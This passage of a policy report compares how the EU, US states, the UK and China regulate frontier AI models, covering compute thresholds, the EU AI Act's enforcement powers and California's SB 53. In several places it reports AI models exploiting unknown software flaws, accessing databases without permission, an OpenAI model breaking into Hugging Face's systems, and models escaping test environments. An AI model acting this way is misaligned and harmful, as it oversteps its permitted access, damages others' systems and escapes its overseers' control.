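# How the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and China govern frontier AI: binding rules, independent evaluation and enforcement

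## What is being compared, and on which measures

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Its developer first trains a neural network to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then trains it further by rewarding good answers and successful actions, which is called reinforcement learning. The finished model can write software, answer scientific questions and, when connected to tools, work through long tasks on a computer with little help. The best-known examples in 2026 are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. Each law on frontier models defines the models it covers differently, so a model can be subject to the European Union's strictest rules and to none of California's.

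This report compares four jurisdictions, each of which relies mainly on a different tool. The EU has a statute, the AI Act. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but California, New York and Illinois have passed their own, and federal officials test models by agreement with the companies. The UK relies mainly on a testing body, the AI Security Institute. China requires companies to file public generative AI services with the internet regulator.

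### Where the developers are

Most of the leading developers are American. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have all agreed to let a US federal centre test their models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Those five and Meta make up nearly all the leading American developers.

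In China, DeepSeek became widely known at the turn of 2025, and Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have since joined it near the frontier. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites independent assessments from mid-2026 that put the best Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates a gap of six or seven months, or thirteen or fourteen if Chinese companies could not learn from American releases. But Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Regulators cannot recall these models once people have copied them.

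The EU and the UK build few frontier models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it. Differences in funding probably explain much of the gap. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the UK, according to figures quoted by Prabhakar and colleagues. European and British officials therefore mostly regulate or test models built elsewhere, while the United States and China have the developers within their own borders. The EU has power over foreign developers because any company that wants to sell there must comply with the AI Act, wherever its offices are. The UK has less legal power and relies largely on having testers to whom companies are willing to give access.

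### Why governments worry

Cyberattack is the danger with the most evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from general release because it could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems without human help. CSIS traces the Trump administration's renewed interest in frontier safety to that episode. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, counts cyber risk among the hazards that are no longer hypothetical, because models have exploited previously unknown flaws and accessed outside databases without permission.

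The concern with biological and chemical weapons is that a model could help a novice complete steps that used to require a trained specialist. Nobody can test that directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a substitute in which evaluators ask novices to simulate the core steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and measure how much the model raises the success rate. The value of this evidence depends on how closely the simulation resembles a real weapons project, so it is more indirect than the evidence on hacking.

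Loss of control means that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system. In late 2026, the route to it that most alarms companies and some officials is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors with little or no human involvement. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported in September that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, up from almost nothing in January. Anthropic measured this itself, and leading a quarter of the work is far from doing it all without people. Still, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But in September President Trump dismissed fears about the technology's risks as "a hoax".

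The laws address these worries unevenly. CSIS found that every American state bill it examined covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human involvement, and that most also cover loss of control. The EU's code of practice also covers societal harms such as large-scale manipulation and damage to fundamental rights. A regime can therefore look stricter simply because it covers more kinds of harm, which is one reason to compare the four on a fixed set of questions.

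### Five questions

1. Whom does the rule bind, and what triggers the duty? A rule may fall on the developer, on the company that offers the service, or on both, and it may start to apply at a certain amount of training, a certain revenue, or the moment the public can use the product.
2. What must developers tell officials or the public? The commonest duty is to write and publish a safety framework, a document in which a developer names the severe risks it tests for and states in advance what it will do on finding them. Duties to report serious incidents come next.
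3. Who tests the models, with what access and how much independence? The tester may be the developer, a government body or a private organisation, and it may see anything from the public product to the company's internal systems.
4. What happens after a breach, and has it happened? A maximum fine in a statute answers only half of this.
5. How does the regime work with the others? Developers sell the same model nearly everywhere, so one government's findings are of use to the rest, if it passes them on.

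### Statutes, codes, commitments and orders

Whether a rule is binding depends first on what kind of instrument it is. A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. It binds everyone in its scope, and breaking it has legal consequences, but it need not be detailed. The AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. CSIS notes that the text contains almost nothing on how to carry out these duties.

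The EU's code of practice supplies that detail. Companies choose whether to sign it, and those that sign use it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

No statute requires companies to keep a voluntary commitment. Twenty AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and a company that falls short of them risks little more than embarrassment. CSIS cites one outside tracker that gave Anthropic a B-minus for keeping the Seoul commitments and the other leading developers a C or worse.

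An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, so it cannot by itself impose a new duty on a private company, though it can tell agencies to use powers that Congress has already given them. The next president can revoke it without Congress. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set the compute threshold that most American state bills still copy, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Trump's order of June 2026 created a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their models.

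Legal force alone is a poor basis for ranking regimes. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that a statute can create a duty but leave the details of how it works to later rules, while non-binding guidance may explain the same practice far better. They recommend comparing everything a government has issued, since looking only at its most famous document can miss both strengths and gaps.

### Compute thresholds

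A law on frontier models has to identify them, preferably before their capabilities are known. The usual method is a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training above which a duty applies. The threshold refers to the total number of operations, not operations per second, as CSIS mistakenly describes it.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm, above 10^25 operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, and California also applies a revenue test of $500 million a year. A cluster of 10,000 AI chips, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach the European threshold in about 29 days and the Californian one in more than nine months. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, whose estimates CSIS uses, listed about eighteen models above the European threshold, of which three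 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) were also above the Californian one.

A training-compute threshold is practical because a developer can calculate the figure before training begins and officials can check it against hardware and bills. For years, more computation was also a fair guide to a more capable model, but that link has weakened. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese technology news report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that some of those models had advanced the frontier. In a second IT之家 report, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

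As training becomes more efficient, equally dangerous models can fall below a fixed compute threshold. Suppose training a model to a certain level of ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations this year, three times California's threshold. If better methods cut that to a third, the next model of equal ability would land exactly on the threshold. After another such cut, it would take about 3 × 10^25 operations, still above the EU's threshold but well below California's, so the duty in California would no longer apply.

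After an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California's officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in the state's law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blames the compute threshold for the omission. That threshold can also cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. Kaplan's figures give OpenAI's o3 a score of 149 and GPT-4.5 a score of 137 on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, but Epoch's list of models above 10^26 includes GPT-4.5 but not o3.

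People disagree about how far the disclosure undermines thresholds. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, called it very bad news for any international agreement that would police AI by monitoring chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could still exceed 10^26. On that reading, the threshold still covers the largest models but misses those just below them, which were capable enough in 2026 to cause trouble.

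Anthropic has recommended since June that the training-compute threshold for large developers drop to 10^25. McCandlish concedes that this would cover more Claude models and probably affect Anthropic more than its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. A lower threshold would help for a while, but as training becomes more efficient, it will become less effective too. A more durable fix is to let regulators cover models below the threshold. The EU's AI Office can designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk. California's law instead includes a finding that smaller or less advanced developers may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that new legislation "may be needed at that time", according to the text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025).

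### Evaluation and audit

In an external evaluation, outsiders test a model, for example by trying to make it write an exploit or by measuring how much it helps a novice. In an audit, outsiders check whether a company did what its own safety framework, a standard or the law requires. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but the results can differ. A developer with a dangerous model can pass an audit by following a weak framework, and a company that skipped many of its own procedures can still produce a harmless model.

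California has one act for organisations that assess models for safety and risk, and another for auditors who assess compliance with state law (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). In practice the terms are not always kept separate, and Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, calls both groups auditors. More importantly, Moses points out that neither act requires developers to give anyone access.

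How much an outside evaluator can learn depends on its access. Some testers can only type prompts into the public product. Anthropic, by contrast, plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what its own employees have, according to Ghaffary. Independence is a separate matter, and deeper access can weaken it, because whoever grants the access can also end it. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. A panel advising the governor has suggested that state officials assign evaluators to developers, so that developers no longer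 pick and hire their own.

### Powers on paper and powers in use

Most comparisons of AI regulation compare texts. Prabhakar and colleagues state that their framework scores what a government's policies provide on paper and does not estimate whether enforcement succeeds. This distinction is important for frontier models because nearly all the rules governing them are new.

California again shows the stages between proposing a rule and enforcing it. In November 2026 the governor's panel proposed that officials should be able to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, but no such power exists yet. State law already provides for a register of auditors, but it starts only in 2029. The duty to report critical incidents is in force, but it did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in. The state's attorney general has used an existing power to sue OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents,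 but the case has not reached judgment.

Officials may also use a law that has little to do with AI safety. On 12 June 2026, the same month that Trump issued an order setting up voluntary testing, the US government used export controls to block foreign citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

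## The EU AI Act and its first months of enforcement

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions have been taking effect in stages. The chapter that matters most for frontier models covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Companies that offer these models in the EU, called "providers", have had duties since August 2025, but for the first year nobody could punish them for neglecting those duties. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to investigate providers, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office.

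In March 2026, during the year without enforcement, Bertuzzi (2026) cited an official as saying that some smaller providers had been forthcoming with the AI Office while larger ones hesitated to share information. That information included a summary of their training data, which the Act already required them to publish.

### What the Digital Omnibus left alone

In July 2026 the EU postponed a large part of the Act but did not postpone its rules for frontier models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, delays the main duties for high-risk AI systems, which are particular applications in sensitive areas such as hiring or medical devices. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for systems that count as high-risk because of what people use them for, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for systems that form part of products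 already under EU safety law.

The legislators said they postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards companies need were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. Neither reason carries much weight for general-purpose models, because the Commission alone supervises their providers and a code of practice already fills the place of the missing standards. The delay also affects only three sections of Chapter III of the Act, while the duties for these models are in Chapter V. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* also concluded, while the amendment was still under negotiation, that postponing the high-risk rules would have no direct effect on the AI Office's powers over model providers.

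### Which models carry systemic risk

The threshold for the general-purpose rules is low. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. The example cluster of 10,000 chips from the previous section would pass that threshold in about seven hours. The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher, at 10^25.

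Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, reserves the stricter duties for models with "high impact capabilities". A model above the training-compute threshold is only presumed to have them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts set up under the Act.

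Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Providers usually know in advance, because they plan their computing budgets before training. If a company approves a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations in March and the run ends in July, it knows in March that the model will meet the condition. On the wording of the article, its notice is due within two weeks of the approval, long before there is a finished model to test.

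With the notice, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument poorly supported, the model stays in the stricter class. If a provider sends no notice, the Commission can still designate its model after learning of it another way. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation made under the Commission's own criteria, but only after six months and with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in this class and keep it current.

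Article 51 also obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. It would do this by delegated act, a rule the Commission writes itself, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Commission describes the threshold as under review. Designating a single model ought to be quicker than changing the threshold, but officials have to know about the model first. A provider whose model falls below 10^25 has considerable discretion to conclude that the model lacks high impact capabilities and that it need not notify the Commission.

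### What every provider must document

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, however modest the model. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, covering how it trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
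- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers only have to publish the summary. They can keep the technical documentation on file until an official asks for it, and officials must then protect any trade secrets in it.

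Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties in the list if the licence lets people use, modify and share the model, and if they publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. Models with systemic risk get no exemption. This matters most for the Chinese companies that lead in open-weight models, because a model of theirs trained with more than 10^25 operations requires the same paperwork as a closed American one if they offer it in Europe.

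Thousands of companies modify models made by others, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this makes a company a provider only in exceptional cases. It also sets out when a provider's duties cover a model that is not sold on its own. The duties also apply when a company uses a model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service it offers to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

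### What the most capable models add

Article 55 adds four briefly worded duties for models with systemic risk. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces the full list.

The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise at EU level, including risks from developing the model as well as from selling and using it. Covering development is probably the article's most useful feature, given what happened during tests in the summer of 2026, because it means a provider cannot leave an accident during testing out of its risk assessment.

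Article 55 also requires the provider to track and document serious incidents and to report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it sets no number of days. On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes as a way to demonstrate compliance with this duty. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Without that assurance, companies would have a strong reason to argue that an incident was not serious.

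The last duty is to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The danger is theft, since someone who steals the model's weights can run it without the provider's safeguards.

### The code of practice and who signed it

The code of practice has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and a chapter on safety and security for providers whose models carry systemic risk. Under Articles 53 and 55, providers may rely on the code to show compliance only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official technical standard that they can follow instead. A company that signs does not have to devise its own method of complying and defend it to the officials who will judge it.

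Signing the code of practice protects a company less than following a harmonised standard would. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law on the points the standard covers. According to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the code grants no such presumption and has "limited legal effect". For that reason, the legislators removed the Commission's power to approve codes by a formal act, leaving only an assessment of whether a code is adequate. A signatory can still be in breach of the law, but under Article 101 the Commission must take its commitments in the code into account when setting a fine.

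Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code of practice, according to Soares. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to justify its methods to the Commission on documentation and copyright. Meta has not signed, so it has to justify its methods on every duty. None of the signatories Soares names is Chinese.

Even the code leaves room for interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, is devoted to one commitment in the safety chapter, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. A signatory must allocate four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the allocation in its safety framework. It must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information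 and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. The report interprets the commitment by its wording, legal context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a checklist. Article 55 contains nothing so specific. If the AI Office adopts the checklist, it could find a company's internal arrangements inadequate without testing any of its models.

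### Who does the testing

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate its model, but it does not require outside participation or give outsiders a right of access. A provider that tests its own model with good methods and records what it did has met the wording of the evaluation requirement.

The AI Office's first safety requests asked providers about independent external evaluations of their models, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. The Office can ask this without claiming that the Act makes such evaluations compulsory, because it may request any information it needs to judge compliance, and independent checking affects how credible a result is. The Office could go further and argue that state-of-the-art evaluation now includes independent testing, since leading developers already invite outsiders to test their models. On the text alone, providers have the better argument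 that it does not, because where the EU's legislators wanted an independent body to assess a product, as they did for certain high-risk systems, they wrote the requirement into the law.

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, regards this reliance on the companies' own word as a central weakness. In a letter to EU leaders, it and the think tanks CeSIA and Pour Demain said that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies tell it, such as their compute use and evaluation results. Verifying compute use matters because the 10^25 presumption depends on a figure that the provider itself calculates.

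The Commission seems to prefer testing models itself to obliging companies to hire outside evaluators. In September a spokesman told reporters that it was building secure test environments to examine advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, whose work includes model testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Contractors will provide some of the expertise, and the Commission has put out a tender for technical help with AI safety, part of which concerns testing AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Unlike private evaluators, officials do not depend on the developer for work, but they can test only as often as the Commission's staff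 and contractors can manage.

Before August 2026, officials relied on companies to offer access to their models, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, as promising that once the full powers took effect, companies would have to comply with information requests and, where necessary, give access to their models.

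### The AI Office's powers, from questions to fines

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under Article 91 it can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. Lawyers may reply for a client, but the client remains responsible for the answers.

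Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can do so to check the provider's compliance when the answers to an information request were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, which requires no prior request. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can ask for access through an API, the interface that lets software use a model, or through "further appropriate technical means", which include source code. On paper, this is deeper access than many outside evaluators in the industry have.

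Article 93 lets the Commission order changes. The Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the duty of foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU. That clause oddly omits Article 55, which contains all the safety duties. The Commission can request measures under the clause without evaluating a model, but to order a company to reduce a systemic risk, it must first carry out an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern".

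The same article also allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The only test for this most drastic step is the general condition that a measure be necessary and appropriate. A company can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make those commitments binding and then close the matter. Withdrawal is straightforward only for a model that runs on its provider's servers.

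Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million, so it sets the maximum for every large developer. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Because the cap is based on the previous year's turnover, a developer whose revenue has since tripled could be fined at most 1% of its current revenue.

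The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act, for ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly, for refusing access to a model, and for disobeying a measure under Article 93. In each case the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

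The law does not require officials to take these steps in order, although critics and journalists often call the sequence an escalation ladder. Officials can impose a fine for an unanswered letter before any evaluation, and can evaluate systemic risk before sending any letter. Breaching an Article 55 duty is also grounds for a fine in itself, which partly makes up for the gap in Article 93.

Articles 92 and 101 require the Commission to adopt implementing acts, which are detailed rules that a committee of member states' representatives votes on. The rules under Article 92 must set out how evaluations work in practice and how the Commission selects independent experts. Those under Article 101 must set out the procedure and the safeguards for companies in cases that may end in a fine. A provider with good lawyers will check every step of a first case against these rules, so the quality of the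 rules will affect whether early decisions survive in court.

### Alerts, whistleblowers and complaints

Officials in Brussels will often depend on others to notice problems. Among the advisory bodies, the Scientific Panel has the strongest position. Its "qualified alert" can prompt the Commission to designate a model as carrying systemic risk, or the AI Office to evaluate it. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs from a provider, and the Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Two other advisory bodies are less involved with individual models. The AI Board coordinates the member states, and the advisory forum brings together industry, start-ups, civil society and academia, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026).

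In August the AI Office also opened three reporting channels, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) compares. The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can report anonymously in any EU language and stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox. This is probably the most useful of the three channels for frontier models, because evidence of a skipped test or a concealed incident is usually inside the company.

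A second channel is for "downstream" providers, the companies that build products on another company's model. They can complain that the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. According to Mondaq, a complaint settles nothing by itself but can give the AI Office a factual basis for opening an inquiry. Businesses that depend on a model may hesitate to report its supplier, and their complaints will more likely concern missing documentation than risks such as biological weapons.

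Members of the public can use a complaints tool to report AI systems under the Office's authority, but it does not cover the duties of model providers. Complainants must identify themselves. People who neither work with a frontier model's developer nor build on the model have no dedicated route for reporting a breach of Article 55.

### The first requests

The Commission used its new powers within weeks to send its first requests for information, though published accounts disagree about the day. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers and he describes the heading on the document. Also, 29 August was a Saturday, when officials would be unlikely to send formal letters. The later date may come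 from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) places on that weekend.

A provider could easily misread that heading, "Simple request for information". For certain AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, a provider need not answer a simple request and can be punished only if its answer is false or misleading, according to Mondaq. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. The provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not.

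According to Mondaq the requests fell into two groups:

| | Safety requests | Training-data requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Developers of some of the most advanced models | More than 30 companies that had published no detailed training summary and had taken no part in informal talks with the AI Office |
| Subject | Safety, security, independent external evaluation, monitoring after release | Compliance with copyright law, and the missing summaries |
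| Main purpose | To check safeguards against physical, human and AI-related risks | To let rights holders find out whether companies used their work |

If Mondaq's breakdown is right, most of the "dozens" of companies questioned had failed to publish a document about their training data, and only a smaller group of leading developers had to answer questions about the safety of their models. Mätzler describes the same split, in which providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Much of the press gave a simpler account. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), for example, linked the requests, sent to more than 30 companies, to the summer's security incidents. Boursorama reported the same number and said the requests concerned safety and copyright, but did not break down the recipients by topic.

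The Commission did not name the companies it had asked for information. By October it was public that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported. In November the Commission asked both companies further questions about their safety incidents.

The requests confirm what Bertuzzi's official had described in March. More than 30 companies had gone a year without publishing a summary on the template that the AI Office supplies, which is one of the clearest duties in the Act. This suggests that compliance with the vaguer duties of Article 55 may also be poor, since outsiders cannot easily see when a document is missing.

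Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* notes that the Commission had published no findings against anyone. Public accounts up to early December 2026 describe requests and follow-up questions, but no evaluation under Article 92, formal proceeding or fine against a model provider. The AI Office can hold structured dialogues in private, so some of its work may not be visible.

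### Dialogue or pressure

Shortly before the powers took effect, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers while monitoring the market and listening to national regulators and citizens. Mätzler, who saw the preparatory period from the companies' side, describes the Office's approach then as very cooperative.

Researchers and civil-society groups had asked for more. In an open letter, they urged the Commission's leaders to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve", arguing that the regime would lose credibility if it never led to penalties. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped organise the letter, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. She advised the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She suggested that it could start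 with cyber risks but should not neglect biological weapons or loss of control just because neither had yet produced a visible warning.

Dialogue works better when a company knows that silence will have consequences. The Commission had already tried a year of informal contact, and the larger providers held back. The argument for dialogue is that Article 55 is short, the code is new, and companies know much more about their models than officials do. A regulator that starts with fines may also get lawyers' letters instead of candid answers.

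The Commission's language hardened. In September, after models had broken out of test environments in several incidents, its spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, etailment reported. In October Virkkunen said that the industry's warnings of catastrophe might be partly marketing, and that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should keep it off the market.

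Staff numbers limit what the Office can do. It had 145 people in six teams in July, according to the official who spoke to Soares, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Touzet's estimate of about 35 people on enforcement appears to count only the compliance team. Pisonero Hernández had earlier reported 140 staff, 40 of them working on safety, so the Office hardly grew as its powers approached. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for its new enforcement work, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare, compared with the 72 who worked in the compliance and safety teams in July.

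The Digital Omnibus left the rules for models unchanged but gave the Office more work. The Office now also supervises AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group, where previously the same company had to have made both, and AI that forms part of very large online platforms and search engines. The preamble urges the Commission to give the Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise but does not require it, and staffing depends on the budget. Staff must also read the 30 or so replies about training data, which leaves less time for the handful of developers that Touzet would put first.

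Fines also carry political risk. After the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Nearly every leading frontier developer is American. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the data-management company Veeam, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, as he says happened under the EU's data-protection and cybersecurity laws. He thinks companies should worry more about being ordered to stop using a system until they can prove compliance. Weijdema works for a vendor, but his forecast fits the Commission's incentives, since a corrective order is easier to defend in Washington than a fine of several hundred million euros.

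By late November, The Future Society and its co-signatories were asking for the requests to lead to evaluations and, where justified, to market removal and fines. Four months is not long for a regulator with 34 compliance staff, and officials trying to show that a provider broke the rules need to read its answers before they can call them insufficient. But the AI Office could have begun an evaluation of systemic risk on 2 August, after consulting the AI Board, without waiting for those answers. Uuk's summary of the Board's meeting on 18 November covers autonomous vehicles, support for small companies and new rules of procedure, but mentions no plan to evaluate a model.

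## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

No American official has powers like those of the EU's AI Office. Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so the only binding duties written specifically for their developers come from the states. California passed the first such law in September 2025, followed by New York in December and Illinois in July 2026. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report the most serious incidents. Their definitions are so similar that the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as a set that appears to be deliberately coordinated.

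### From a veto to a blueprint

California first tried a much stricter bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have placed duties on developers, operators of the computing clusters that train models, and auditors. It also had a "kill switch" provision for shutting a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. CSIS quotes his objection that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

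Newsom then commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, which came out in June 2025 and favoured transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted much of this, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 covers only the largest models, a limit Newsom had given as a reason for his veto.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology companies' lobbying had weakened the bill. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a mid-2025 draft required developers to report incidents to the attorney general, who could also redefine by regulation which developers the law covered. Under the final text, developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.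 But one change broadened the law by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York soon followed it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the original text with one close to California's. The original bill, as MultiState described it, would have forbidden a developer to release a model that it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the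 replacement contains no such ban.

### Whom the laws cover

New York and Illinois copied California's two thresholds, 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations to pretrain a model and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning crosses the threshold. A company above the compute threshold is a frontier developer, and it is a "large" frontier developer if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, also exceeds the revenue threshold.

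A smaller company above the compute threshold must report incidents and publish basic facts about its models. But the million-dollar penalties in all three acts apply only to large developers, so the smaller company risks little if it does neither.

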